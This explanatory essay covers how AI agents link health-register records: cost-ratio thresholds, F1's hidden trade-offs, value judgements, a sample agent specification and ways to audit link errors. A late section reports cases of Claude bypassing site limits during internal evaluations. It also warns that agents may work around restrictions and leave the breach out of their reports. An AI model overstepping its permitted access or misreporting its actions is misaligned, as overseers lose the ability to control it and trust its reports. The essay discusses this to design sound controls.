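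How much the threshold matters depends on the data. In the hospital admissions from 2010 to 2015, when few records lacked an NHS number, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found 0.4% false matches at all three trial settings, while missed matches ranged only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Most of those pairs were so clear that even a huge change in the cost ratio would have changed the decision for few of them. In the older records, the strict setting nearly tripled the missed matches. The cost ratio therefore mostly affects people with incomplete records.

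### When the odds are wrong

The rule depends on accurate odds, and the prior odds are easy to get wrong. If only 100,000 people appeared in both registers, the prior odds would be one to ten million, and every cut-off would have to rise by 3.3 points to keep the same cost ratio.

Kaivanto and Steel show how large this effect can be with tuberculosis testing. They apply a published cost ratio of 1/400, which treats a missed case as 400 times as bad as a false alarm, to one hypothetical test in three populations. At the US prevalence of 0.05%, the best threshold catches 14% of cases. At Romania's prevalence of 0.12%, it catches 40%. At 0.87%, the prevalence in Zambia's Lusaka province, it catches 96% but also flags 78% of healthy people. An agent that reuses its cut-off from one pair of registers on another makes the same mistake as a doctor who uses the American threshold in Lusaka.

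Blocking also changes the prior. Suppose the agent compares only records that share a postcode. With the hospital values, about 680,000 true pairs and 10 million pairs of strangers would get through, so the odds before any further comparison are about 1 to 15. Those odds already include the postcode evidence, so if the agent also adds the 16.05 points for postcode agreement, it counts that evidence twice and overstates the odds by a factor of about 68,000. The opposite mistake is to leave the postcode out of the weight but keep the old cut-off of 21.5. Agreement on birth date and sex is worth only 13.4 points, so the agent would reject every pair without an identity number. For a cost ratio of 3, the correct cut-off after this blocking step is about 5.5.

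A third problem is that adding up the weights of fields that depend on each other makes the odds too extreme. If every record lacked both identity numbers, about 497,000 true pairs would agree on birth date, sex and postcode. If the fields were independent, 670 pairs of strangers would also agree on all three, giving odds of about 740 to 1. But twins who live together could add up to 10,000 false pairs, so the true odds could be as low as 47 to 1. At a cost ratio of 100, the agent would accept all these pairs, when at 47 to 1 it should accept none automatically.

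One remedy is to estimate the chance of a match for each whole combination of fields instead of adding up separate weights, as Harron and colleagues did using pairs whose true status they knew. This requires a sample of known matches that includes enough twins. Many agencies don't have such a sample, and they should treat very high computed odds with some suspicion, especially for people who share a home.

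### Where a reviewer is worth the money

With a person available to check doubtful pairs, the agent has a third option. Suppose a false match costs 1,000, a missed match costs 100 and a review costs 5, in any unit, and that the reviewer is always right. For a pair with match probability p, the expected costs are:

- accept: 1,000 × (1 − p)
- reject: 100 × p
- review: 5

Review has a lower expected cost than rejecting when the match probability p is above 0.05, and a lower expected cost than accepting when p is below 0.995. On the two registers, pairs with weights between about 15.7 and 27.6 should therefore go to review. Without a reviewer, the single cut-off would be a probability of 0.91, where accepting and rejecting both have an expected cost of about 91. Review is therefore not worthwhile for any pair if it costs more than about 91. If it cost 50, the review zone would shrink to probabilities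 between 0.5 and 0.95. The zone narrows further if reviewers make mistakes.

This review zone is based on costs rather than the two tolerable error rates that Fellegi and Sunter used, and it is far from symmetrical. A pair that is 98% likely to be a match still goes to a person, because one false match costs as much as 200 reviews.

An error in the odds can put a pair on the wrong side of the zone's limits. The twins' pair has a weight of 29.5, which is above the zone, so the agent would accept it without review. But its true odds are perhaps 47 to 1, a probability of about 0.98, so a reviewer should see it. The pair for the person who moved house falls below the zone either way.

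*Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) makes one decision per record, choosing which record in the other file, if any, belongs with it, whereas the agent has so far judged each pair on its own. It sets separate costs for a missed match, a link made when the record has no partner, a link to the wrong partner, and leaving the record undecided for someone to match by hand. A link to the wrong partner should have its own cost because it joins two unrelated records and also leaves the true pair apart. If that cost equals the sum of the costs of the first two errors, the method gives the same answer as the simple odds rule. If it is higher, linking a record that has more than one plausible partner requires stronger evidence.

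*Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) proves a simple form of the per-record rule, but only when missing a match is no worse than linking a record that has no partner. This condition holds for most uses in health care, but not for a programme that would rather contact a few wrong people than miss a sick one.

The cost-based rule can leave a record unlinked when two candidates are about equally likely. Suppose a girl's record has a 49% chance of belonging with one record, a 49% chance of belonging with her twin's, and a 2% chance of having no match. With equal costs, neither candidate passes the 50% threshold, so the agent links nothing, although it is 98% sure that a match exists. *Optimal F-score Clustering for Bipartite Record Linkage* (2023) criticises the rule with a similar example, also with a 2% chance of no match. The criticism is fair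 if the agency wants to count the people who appear in both registers, since either link gives the right count. For a doctor, it is better to leave the record unlinked and send it to a reviewer.

### The cost ratio hidden in F1

Any threshold the agent chooses implies a cost ratio, even if the agency never discusses costs. Often the agent will pick the threshold with the best F1, as the automated pipeline with GPT-5.2 labels did. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that this threshold is half of the best F1 if the match probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the pairs scored at 0.7 really match.

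F1 equals twice the number of true matches accepted, divided by the number of pairs accepted plus the number of true matches that exist. Accepting one more pair with match probability p adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1, so accepting more pairs no longer raises F1 once p falls to half of F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result with calculus.

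If the best F1 is 0.9, the agent accepts pairs with a match probability of at least 0.45. The odds at that threshold are 0.45 to 0.55, so the agent is acting as if a missed match were about 1.2 times as bad as a false one. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5, so maximising F1 never produces a suitable threshold when false matches are the worse error. In the treatment example above, where the cost ratio is 10, the agent would accept all pairs with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.91, when it should have rejected them or sent them to a person.

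The threshold also falls as the matcher gets worse. If the best F1 is only 0.6, the agent accepts pairs with a match probability as low as 0.3. Lipton and colleagues show that when the scores contain no information, accepting everything maximises expected F1. They also point out that the decision on one case depends on the others in its batch. A case with a probability of 0.1 passes if that is the highest in its batch, but fails in a large batch where all the others stand at 0.5, because the threshold there is about one third. If an agent tuned F1 separately for each hospital, the hospitals with the poorest records would probably get the lowest thresholds, and two patients with identical evidence could get different decisions.

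Hand and Christen (2017), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms*, object to F1 (which they call the F-measure) on related grounds. They show that it equals a weighted average of precision and recall, with weights that depend on the results of the method under test. The relative importance of precision and recall, they argue, should come from the problem and the user. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, give an example with 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive, in which two classifiers both score 0.769. Treating the cases as record pairs gives these counts:

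| | Precision | Recall | False matches | Missed matches | Weight on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matcher | 0.942 | 0.650 | 12 | 105 | 0.592 |
| Second matcher | 0.654 | 0.933 | 148 | 20 | 0.412 |

Weighting errors by the harm they cause separates the two matchers. If a false match is ten times as bad as a missed one, the first matcher causes 225 units of harm and the second 1,500. If a missed match is ten times as bad as a false one, the first causes 1,062 and the second 348. They cause equal harm only when a false match is 0.625 times as bad as a missed one, a ratio that nobody is likely to have chosen deliberately.

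Weighted versions of F1 let the user favour precision or recall, but Christen and colleagues show that the effective weights still depend on the results. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) proposes that institutions state their tolerance for each error as a separate policy setting, then compute the threshold from the data. That separation is sound, and the cost ratio also achieves it. But the proposed score would be a bad choice for record matching because, by design, it does not account for how rare the true cases are. With the policy setting at one half and the identity numbers missing, the score would be higher if everyone who moved house were accepted, along with the 67 million pairs of strangers whose records look just like theirs.

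### Can the expert just report probabilities?

The person who configures the matcher therefore has a say in whose errors matter more. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether experts can avoid such a role, and Richard Rudner made the classic case in 1953 that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. This is now called the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk means the risk of error in going beyond the evidence. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended it to choices scientists make earlier in their research, such as whether to record a doubtful tissue sample as malignant.

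Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the argument to software that sorts cases into two classes. A bank that wants to grow will treat refusing a good borrower as the worse error, while a cautious bank will worry more about lending to a bad one. The two banks should build different models from the same data, and nothing in the data shows which is right. The argument applies directly to record matching. Karaca also holds that choosing F1 to measure a model is a purely factual matter, free of social values, but this is hard to accept given the result of Lipton and colleagues. Calculating F1 for a finished set of links is factual, but using F1 to choose the threshold sets a cost ratio below 1.

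Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to the people who must act. Jeffrey imagined a doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine that might contain live virus, and a vet deciding whether to give the same vaccine to a monkey. Both can use the same probability that the vaccine is safe to make their own decisions, even though a single verdict wouldn't serve both.

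It is useful for the agent to store a match probability with every link, because each user of the data can then choose a threshold. A hospital can use only links above 0.99, while a statistician uses everything above 0.5. A statistician may not need a threshold at all. Harron and colleagues tested this on 20,924 intensive care admissions of children at two hospitals, of which 1,496 had a bloodstream infection according to laboratory records. They removed the unique identifiers, linked the files again on birth date, sex and a phonetic code for the surname, and counted the infections. With two versions of the usual cut-off, they counted 1,316 and 1,287. With a method that carried the match probabilities into the analysis, they counted 1,481 and 1,457. This method also gave a closer estimate of the true difference in infection rates between the two hospitals.

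Reporting probabilities reduces the number of value judgements hidden in the links, but some remain. The probability method accepted links above a probability of 0.9, discarded those below 0.2, and had a setting for how far to trust the candidate records. In simulated files with 1,000 true infections and errors in 10% of the identifiers, changing this setting moved the count from 1,038 to 860. When the simulated errors were concentrated in one hospital, both the cut-off method and the probability method roughly doubled the apparent difference between hospitals.

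Jeffrey's reply runs into more trouble when a possible match requires a yes-or-no action. Two patient charts are either merged or kept separate, even if the match probability is 93%. A nurse who opens a chart at night sees the allergy or doesn't, and has no time to work out a cost ratio. An election office either cancels a registration or leaves it. In such cases somebody sets a default for everyone, and if the agency doesn't, the agent or the software's developer will.

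The probabilities also depend on earlier decisions, as Douglas and the philosopher Daniel Steel have argued against Jeffrey. If the agent blocks on postcode, about 320,000 of the million true pairs never receive a probability, so no user can link the records of people who move by lowering the threshold. Scoring a missing NHS number as a disagreement, as Hagger-Johnson and colleagues seem to have done, also changes the probabilities, because it divides a pair's odds by ten. For the most common kind of link that the old hospital rule missed, this lowers the weight from 28.0 to 24.7. At a cost ratio of 100, the register would link these patients' records at the higher weight but not at the lower one.

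Some philosophers think this argument goes too far. Wendy Parker, replying to a similar claim about climate models, holds that it exaggerates the influence of social values on estimates of uncertainty. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue more generally that science can set its standards of evidence without social values, that bringing such values in would weaken its conclusions, and that deciding what the evidence supports is a different task from deciding what to do. For record matching, their last point is a good reason to keep the estimated probability separate from the cost ratio. An agent that lowered its probabilities because false matches are dangerous would count the danger twice if the threshold already allowed for it. But accepting a link in a live register is a decision about what to do, so even on their view the costs should inform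 it.

### Whose costs, and which harms have a price

Setting the threshold from costs requires deciding whose costs count. Karaca ties them to a model's intended users, which in the lending example means the bank and not the applicant it wrongly refuses. By that standard, TransUnion's name-only matching might have been acceptable, because its users were dealers who feared selling a car to someone on the sanctions list.

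The published tuberculosis ratio of 1/400 has a similar weakness, because it partly reflects what doctors stood to gain. Kaivanto and Steel report that it came from asking physicians how they valued correct and mistaken diagnoses. The list of things to consider included the benefit to the patient and to society, but also the physician's fee, self-esteem and reputation with colleagues.

Counting only one party's costs can change the decision entirely, as the lead poisoning figures show. Nearly all of the $6,159 for a missed case is indirect cost, which the researchers based on lost human capital. In direct medical costs alone, missing a poisoned child cost $63 and diagnosing one cost $1,463. For someone who pays only the medical bills, a missed case saves $1,400, so applying the rule would mean never diagnosing anyone. A records office judged on its own budget could similarly decide against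 links that create work for it.

Sometimes nobody now in the office chose the values. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) discusses people who apply a convention or rely on opaque software without knowing what trade-off it contains. The trade-off may come from an institution or from experts long ago, and it can persist after everyone has forgotten the reasons. Magnus calls this value inertia, a term borrowed from Per Wikman-Svahn. An agent that uses a matching package's default threshold inherits such a trade-off. Magnus concludes that handling these risks is a social and political task as well as a personal one, and points to procedures that bring the affected groups into the decision. An agency could ask patients and claimants for their own cost ratios before it sets the agent's.

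They may well object that some of these harms have no price. Kaivanto and Steel acknowledge that putting a money value on health takes a separate, expensive and difficult study, and they cite one analysis that counted only deaths and left out pain, inconvenience and money. But the threshold rule requires only an estimate of how many missed matches are as bad as one false match, and people can often give a range for that even when they would refuse to name a sum. If clinicians say 10 and patients say 100, the cut-off for the two registers lies between 23.3 and 26.6. The two groups disagree only about the pairs inside that range, and the agency can send these to a reviewer or show examples to both groups.

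A range doesn't help someone who thinks no number of missed matches could justify a stranger's "do not resuscitate" order appearing in a patient's chart. Taken literally, that view makes the cost ratio infinite, so the agent could never link two charts on uncertain evidence. But patients also die when their charts aren't linked, because a doctor never saw the allergy recorded in the other chart. A more workable approach could be for the agent to link charts at an ordinary threshold and for a person to confirm the patient's identity before any resuscitation order carries over.

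## Writing the agent's instructions and limits

Once the agency has a cost ratio and cut-offs, it has to write instructions that the agent can't satisfy in the wrong way. An obvious starting point is the objective that Papadakis and colleagues propose for agentic entity resolution. At each step, the agent picks the tool and settings with the highest expected value of

accuracy − λ₁ × cost − λ₂ × latency

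The two λ values determine how much accuracy the agent should give up to save money or time. The formula doesn't define accuracy, but the term usually means the share of decisions that are right. Under that definition, every wrong decision counts the same.

Suppose blocking leaves 10,000 pairs, half of them true matches, and the agent can use either a loose matcher or a strict one. With invented results, the two might compare like this:

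| | Loose matcher | Strict matcher |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | 100 | 0 |
| Missed matches | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.9901 | 0.9899 |
| Harm if a false match is ten times as bad as a missed one | 1,000 | 100 |

These results score the same under the objective. If the loose matcher costs a cent less or finishes a second sooner, the agent will choose it and do ten times the harm. Replacing accuracy with F1 makes the problem slightly worse, because the loose matcher then scores higher even at equal cost.

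Accuracy has the same weakness as specificity when calculated over all trillion possible pairs. An agent that linked no records would score 99.9999%, so linking nothing might be the best way to maximize accuracy.

The objective also sends the wrong pairs to reviewers. Accepting a pair with match probability p gives an expected accuracy of p, and rejecting it gives 1 − p. Sending it to a reviewer who is always right gives 1 − c, where c is the weighted cost and delay of the review. Review is therefore best when p lies between c and 1 − c, a range always centred on one half. With the costs used earlier (1,000 for a false match, 100 for a missed match and 5 for a review), the review zone should run from 0.05 to 0.995, which no values of λ₁ and λ₂ can produce. If c is 0.05, the agent accepts every pair above 0.95 without review, including the twins' pair at about 0.98. If c is 0.005, reviewers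 see the twins' pair, but also every pair between 0.005 and 0.05, which the agent should have rejected.

Papadakis and colleagues mention two alternatives, maximising accuracy within a fixed budget and minimising cost at a target accuracy. Neither solves the problem, because both use the same accuracy measure. With a target of 99%, both matchers in the table pass, and the agent takes the cheaper one.

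The harm from errors is a better objective than accuracy. It equals the number of false matches, multiplied by the harm of a false match relative to a missed one, plus the number of missed matches. The agent then minimises the sum of this harm, the money spent and the delay, all expressed in the same units.

The agent also should not be able to choose the match threshold at run time. Suppose it starts with a threshold of 23.3, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 10, and lowers it to 19.9 halfway through because its review budget is running out. It is then treating the two errors as equally bad for the remaining patients, although nobody at the agency decided that. An agent with the corrected objective could in principle work out the right threshold itself, but it would need accurate match probabilities, and a fixed number is much easier for staff to check.

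### What counts as the same entity

The agent also needs a definition of an entity before it can count errors. In the Sakura Sushi example, joining the Portland and Seattle restaurants was an error only because Pavani and colleagues had defined an entity as one physical location. Joining them would be correct for someone counting restaurant brands.

Pavani and colleagues give a harder case, in which two food-court restaurants, Sakura Sushi and Thai Orchid, share a phone number, address and city. A generic matcher joins them, but a person who knows the trade keeps them apart because food-court tenants often share a phone. The team argues that software can't learn this rule from the data without labelled examples that organisations don't have.

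Their remedy is to write an operating procedure for each dataset, kept as a structured file with a version number. It contains the rules that the language model drafts and the domain expert revises. The file is also the prompt for the language model that labels example pairs, and a record of why the pipeline matched what it did. Procedures vary a lot between datasets, and even two sets of bibliographic records needed different structures.

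The team's published excerpt for restaurants ranks name and phone number as critical and address as high importance. Names may differ by an abbreviation or by up to two characters. Two records match if at least two critical fields agree and none conflicts. They don't match if two critical fields conflict. They go to review if one field conflicts and at least two high-importance fields agree.

These rules give no answer for the food court. The names conflict while the phone numbers and addresses agree, so neither the match rule nor the non-match rule applies. The review rule requires two agreeing fields of high importance, and the excerpt lists only one. Unless critical fields also count as high, an agent would have to improvise, even though the team uses this case to explain why it writes procedures. An agency can catch such gaps with little effort by running a draft on a few dozen awkward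 cases and checking that each one gets exactly one outcome.

An error limit for an agent should apply to the finished clusters, because high scores on test pairs don't guarantee accurate clusters. The pipeline's matchers had an F1 above 0.96 on the test pairs for five of the six datasets and 0.541 on the sixth. But on the 5-million-record dataset, F1 was 0.993 on the test pairs while precision after clustering was only 0.5, so half of the pairs grouped together were wrong. Compared with the test set, the full file probably contains many more similar records that refer to different entities.

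It is hard to say how much the written procedures helped, because no experiment ran the pipeline without one. The team also used only public data, one language model for labelling and one random seed, and did not record how many hours the experts spent.

For the two health registers, the definition "one entity is one person" leaves several questions open. A newborn's first notes may be in the mother's record. An adopted child may have a new name and number, and the family may not want them linked to the old ones, or the law may forbid it. Staff may have entered made-up patients as tests. If the instructions don't cover these cases, the agent will decide them, perhaps differently each time.

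### Cleaning choices that change who matches

An agent that links records will usually clean them first, and many cleaning steps amount to matching decisions. For example, removing the suffix "Jr" helps the agent match a man whose suffix appears in only one register. But a father and son may have the same name and address, and if one record lacks a birth date, the suffix may be the only recorded difference between them. A safer instruction is to ignore the suffix when one record lacks it and to treat "Jr" and "Sr" as a disagreement.

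Normalising names has the same problem. Allowing two characters to differ is reasonable for a misspelled restaurant name, but Emma and Ella also differ by two characters. If they are twins, the agent would treat the only field that distinguishes them as a typing error.

Filling gaps is probably more dangerous, because it can create evidence. Suppose two records agree on birth date and sex, but one has no postcode. The match weight is 13.4, which on the two registers means odds of about 91 to 1 against a match. If the agent copies the postcode from the other record because the two look alike, the weight rises to 29.5 and the odds become about 740 to 1 in favour, although there is no new information. Default values, such as the first-of-the-month birthdays in the voter files, do similar damage.

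Deleting outliers can hide mistakes or remove the patients who matter most. A chart with 60 admissions in a year may combine two people's records, or it may belong to one very ill person. The agent should flag such a record without changing it.

If the agency merges records, someone also has to choose which value to keep when they differ. Keeping the newest works for a phone number, but for allergies it could replace "penicillin" with a later "no known allergies" that a clerk entered without asking. The merged record should keep both allergy entries and show that they conflict.

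*Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, finds that cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against inventing corrections and accumulating errors. Experiments from later that year show how both can happen.

In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would keep a recorded value that contradicted facts learned in training. They took 57 well-known films and listed the wrong director for each in both the input and the answer key, so the right response was to keep it. For *Taken*, they replaced Pierre Morel with Stanley Kubrick. Given an ordinary prompt to fix errors and preserve correct cells, four commercial models restored the real director for 39 to 57 of the films. When the prompt said that evidence in the table took priority over outside knowledge, GPT-6.1-Sol restored none, but Qwen3.8-Max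 still restored 23. The models never inserted the real director when the film had an invented name.

This exact error should be rare in a health register because models have learned nothing about most patients, although they have learned about hospitals and towns. Under the ordinary prompt, they replaced cities less often than directors, in at most 4% of hospital cases and at most 14% of brewery cases. The instruction clearly helped, but how much depended on the model. Even zero in 57 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. An agency should therefore name the source that takes priority, then plant some unusual but correct values and check that the agent leaves them unchanged.

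The same experiments show why good scores on public data may not carry over to a register. Some film records gave the year as a range, and the cleaner had to pick the right year from it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 91% of the time with real film titles and 18% with invented ones, even though the candidate years were the same.

A reference table doesn't guarantee a good instruction either, because it may contain errors, and a program can then earn credit for making the data worse. In a popular test set of medical articles, a spreadsheet had apparently garbled the dates in the reference table, turning 1/1/13 into 1/13/01. Yang and colleagues found that one cleaning program earned credit for 461 repairs, 434 of which reproduced this error. When they checked a sample of the dates against PubMed, an index of medical research, the original year was right in 42 of 44 cases and the reference year in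 only one.

Without a reference table, a cautious agent may make no repairs, and an instruction that only forbids unsafe changes would allow this. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, compared seven setups on financial, clinical and radiation-monitoring data with planted errors. The most cautious agent made no unsafe changes and no repairs. Its F1 for detecting errors was 0.421, against 0.561 for a conventional program that used no language model. Even the best setup found the right replacement value for only about 3% of the repairs that could be checked. The agents saw at most ten sample records in their prompts, so a better-equipped agent might do much better.

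Fadlallah's list of permitted actions is still useful. The agent can repair a value, repair it under stated conditions, flag it, preserve it, send it to a person or reject a proposed repair. It may repair a value only if the evidence is sufficient, a program can check the rule and someone can reverse the change.

An agent may also choose its own rules for finding errors. If nearly all records with a given postcode name the same town, a record that names another town is suspect. Software can find thousands of such rules and usually ranks them by strength, or how closely the data follow them. Wan and Han (2026), in *Strength Is Not Value*, tested whether the strongest rules are also the best at finding errors. They planted errors in three real tables and added up each rule's false alarms and missed errors, counting each missed error as anywhere from a tenth of a false alarm to ten false alarms.

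On the hospital and claims tables, the top-ranked rule was never the lowest-cost rule at any of these cost ratios, in 1,095 runs. In the claims table, the top rule always used the claim number to predict another field. Each claim number appears only once, so no record can contradict the rule, which means it fits the data perfectly but catches no errors. On the census table, one of the three strength measures ranked the lowest-cost rule first in 31 of 60 runs, and the other two never did.

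Excluding columns with a unique value in every row would prevent the most basic of these failures. The errors were artificial, and Wan and Han found that the results changed with the method used to flag suspicious cells, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But an agent told to use "the most reliable rules" could easily choose some that never find an error. It should choose rules by how much harm their mistakes do on records with known errors.

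### Weighted costs, error ceilings and fixed rules

The agency can express its decision about harm as a weighted penalty for errors, a limit on false matches or a set of fixed rules. The invented figures below show the results three cut-offs might give on the two registers, with a million true matches to find.

| Cut-off | False matches | Missed matches | False share of accepted links | Harm at a cost ratio of 3 | Harm at a cost ratio of 10 |
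|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 120,000 | 0.1% | 123,000 | 130,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 60,000 | 1.1% | 90,000 | 160,000 |
| Loose | 60,000 | 40,000 | 5.9% | 220,000 | 640,000 |

If the agent minimizes weighted errors, it chooses the middle cut-off at a ratio of 3 and the strict one at a ratio of 10. This rule follows the agency's judgement of harm most closely, but it doesn't limit the number of false matches. If the records are poor enough, the cut-off with the lowest weighted error may still put thousands of patients' records in the wrong chart.

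A ceiling does set a limit and is easier to explain to the public. If false matches must stay below 1% of accepted links and the agent has to find as many true matches as it can, it chooses the strict cut-off. But the ceiling doesn't account for the true matches the agency loses. Moving from the strict to the middle cut-off adds 9,000 false matches and recovers 60,000 true ones, which is worthwhile if the agency considers a false match less than about 6.7 times as bad as a missed one. The 1% ceiling rules out this move even if the agency considers a false match only three times as bad.

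A ceiling can also be too permissive, because the agent can find more matches by using its whole allowance of false links. Suppose 900,000 links are certain, and another 18,000 pairs, all from people with incomplete records, each have an even chance of being a match. If the agent accepts all 18,000, it adds about 9,000 true matches and 9,000 false links. Only 0.98% of all links are then false, which satisfies the ceiling, but half of the new links for people with incomplete records are wrong. If a false link is ten times as bad as a missed match, the agent should have accepted none of these pairs. The certain links keep the overall error rate low even when many uncertain links are wrong, so a ceiling needs separate limits for groups and a minimum probability for each link.

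Fixed rules are the easiest to check. For instance, a program can confirm that the agent never linked two records with different birth dates. Pavani and colleagues use such rules because their customers treat some of them as non-negotiable, and because training can't guarantee that a matcher will always follow them. But fixed rules leave no way to weigh a combination of evidence that nobody foresaw, as the old English hospital rule showed.

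For the two registers, a combination seems best. The cost ratio sets the cut-offs, a ceiling on the false match rate stops the run if errors are higher than expected, and a few fixed rules override the score where it is known to fail. Staff, not the agent, have to check the ceiling by reviewing a sample themselves, because if the agent estimates the false match rate from its own probabilities, overconfidence alone is enough for the run to pass.

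### A sample specification

The page below assumes that doctors will use the links to treat patients. It uses the same invented costs as the earlier review example.

| Item | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Link the two registers so that doctors can see a patient's earlier records. Do not use the links to stop payments, remove anyone from a register or count the population. The head of records owns this page and approves every change to it. |
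| Entity | One entity is one human being. Twins are two entities, and so are a mother and her newborn. A new name, address or NHS number does not make a new person. Send adoption records, test patients and records that seem to describe two people to a reviewer. |
| Harm | Treat one false match as ten times as bad as one missed match. |
| Error ceiling | Keep false matches below 0.5% of accepted links overall. Keep them below 1% in each region, age band and recorded ethnic group, among people without an NHS number, and among people who share a birth date and address with someone else. Records staff will measure these rates on a sample that they choose. If any rate is too high, stop and release no more links. |
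| Permitted sources | Use names, birth dates, sex, current and past addresses, NHS numbers and hospital patient numbers from the two registers and their address history. Do not use diagnoses, web searches or anything you know from elsewhere. |
| Fixed settings | Accept pairs with a match weight above 27.6 and reject pairs below 15.7, unless a rule on this page sends them to a reviewer. Do not change these cut-offs, the field weights, the blocking keys, the treatment of missing values or the version of any model. You may propose changes in writing. |
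| Cleaning | Never alter or delete an original value. Correct spelling and formats only in a separate copy for comparison. Do not fill gaps. Flag unusual values and leave them in place. |
| When to abstain | Send a pair to a reviewer if its weight lies between the cut-offs, if a record has two plausible partners, or if birth date and address agree but the first names differ or one is missing. If you run out of time or money, or the system refuses a request, leave the affected pairs unlinked and list them. |
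| Log | For every decision, record both record numbers, the values compared, their sources, the weight, the rule applied, the action and the version of this page. Log refused requests too. |

The rule about first names is there for twins without identity numbers, whose pair would otherwise pass the upper cut-off.

Staff can also check the ceiling and the cut-off against each other. At a weight of 27.6, a pair should have a 99.5% chance of being a match. Nearly all accepted links will score higher, so the true rate of false matches should be well below 0.5%. If staff measure a rate above 0.5% in a large enough sample, the match probabilities are probably wrong, and it would be a mistake to move the cut-off before finding out why. The limit for groups is looser because small samples give less certain estimates.

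The page names an owner because responsibility gets harder to assign as agents do more. Zhu and colleagues warn that if an agent works beyond its abilities and causes harm, it may be unclear whether the operator or the vendor is liable. An agent following this page would be close to level 2 on their scale, since people have set most of the pipeline and remain responsible for it.

### Limits outside the prompt

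Even well-written instructions can't force an agent to comply, and agents sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, did this. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a limit that applies whether or not the model follows its instructions.

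The agency can do the same with database permissions. The agent's account should be able to read the identifying fields but not the diagnoses. It should be able to add rows to a table of proposed links, which staff release in stages, but not to edit, merge or delete anything in the registers. The cut-offs and field weights should be in a file that the matching program reads and only records staff can change. The database should keep its own log of the account's actions, because an agent that breaks a rule may also leave the breach out of its report. If web searches are forbidden, the agent's computer shouldn't be connected to the web.

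Tight permissions can cause the agent to miss matches. Without access to the address history, for example, it would miss the person who moved house. The agency should therefore grant access to every source on the permitted list, and add others only if the owner agrees.

Permissions also can't prevent every wrong result. An agent that is allowed to write to the comparison copy could still fill in a missing postcode there and raise a pair's score, so the matching program should take postcodes directly from the registers. The database will also accept an incorrect link between Emma's record and Ella's, because the agent is allowed to propose links whether or not they are correct.

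## Measuring errors when the true matches are unknown

The sample specification stops the run if more than 0.5% of accepted links are false, so records staff have to estimate that share without knowing which links are right. They can draw accepted links at random and check each one against old addresses or paper files, or by asking the patients. Missed matches are much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of them to draw from.

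Of the 950,000 links the agent accepted, 10,000 were false, and it missed 60,000 true matches. Someone who checks 1,000 random accepted links will find about ten false ones. Finding one missed match by checking random pairs from the trillion the agent didn't accept takes about 17 million checks on average. Checking only pairs that scored just below the threshold is quicker, but it can't find matches that blocking dropped, because those pairs have no score.

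Quality checks usually focus on precision for this reason, as Boyd, Guiver and colleagues (2016) note in *A simple sampling method for estimating the accuracy of large scale record linkage projects*. This can skew decisions about the threshold, because staff who see only the false matches will see every increase as an improvement.

### How many links to check

If staff check 300 random links and find no false ones, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all the links are false. If 1% were false, the chance that all 300 were right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher share would make a clean sample even less likely. Among a million links, a 1% share would still mean 10,000 false ones.

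| Ceiling on the false share | Links to check, if all prove right | False links still possible in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

If the sample contains one false link, staff must check about 4,740 links in total to show that the share of false links is below the 0.1% ceiling. An agent whose true share is 0.05%, half the ceiling, will still fail the 2,995-link test about 78% of the time, because the sample will contain at least one false link. Staff should plan for a larger sample and set its size before they start. If they keep adding links until the result passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The specification also sets a 1% limit for each population group, so each group needs at least 299 checked links of its own.

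### Why the matcher's probabilities can't replace checking

If a matcher's probabilities are accurate, they can be used to estimate how many of its links are false. For example, about two of every 100 pairs accepted at a probability of 0.98 should be false. Adding up each link's probability of being false gives an estimate for all the links.

In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) tested this on an Italian household survey for which they could work out the true matches. About 70% of the links from one matching program, FastLink, were false, but its probabilities implied that only about 13% were. The task was unusually hard because the programs could compare only sex, birth year, region, marital status and education.

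Match probabilities can also be far too low. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) matched 50,000 historical records of people and sorted the candidate pairs into ten bands by match probability. In one band the average probability was 0.02, yet 71% of the pairs were true matches. Across the seven lowest bands, the probabilities implied about 9,000 true matches, but there were about 98,000. If an agent rejected those bands and used the same probabilities to estimate how many matches it had missed, its estimate would leave out about nine in ten of them.

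Robach and colleagues propose adding invented records to one of the files instead. Software generates these records to resemble the real ones, but they belong to nobody, so any link to them must be false. Suppose staff add 100,000 invented people to a register of one million real people, and the agent links 1,000 of the invented people to someone in a second register. There are ten times as many real records, so the agent has probably made about 10,000 false links among them. If it linked 950,000 real records in total, about 1.05% of those links are false.

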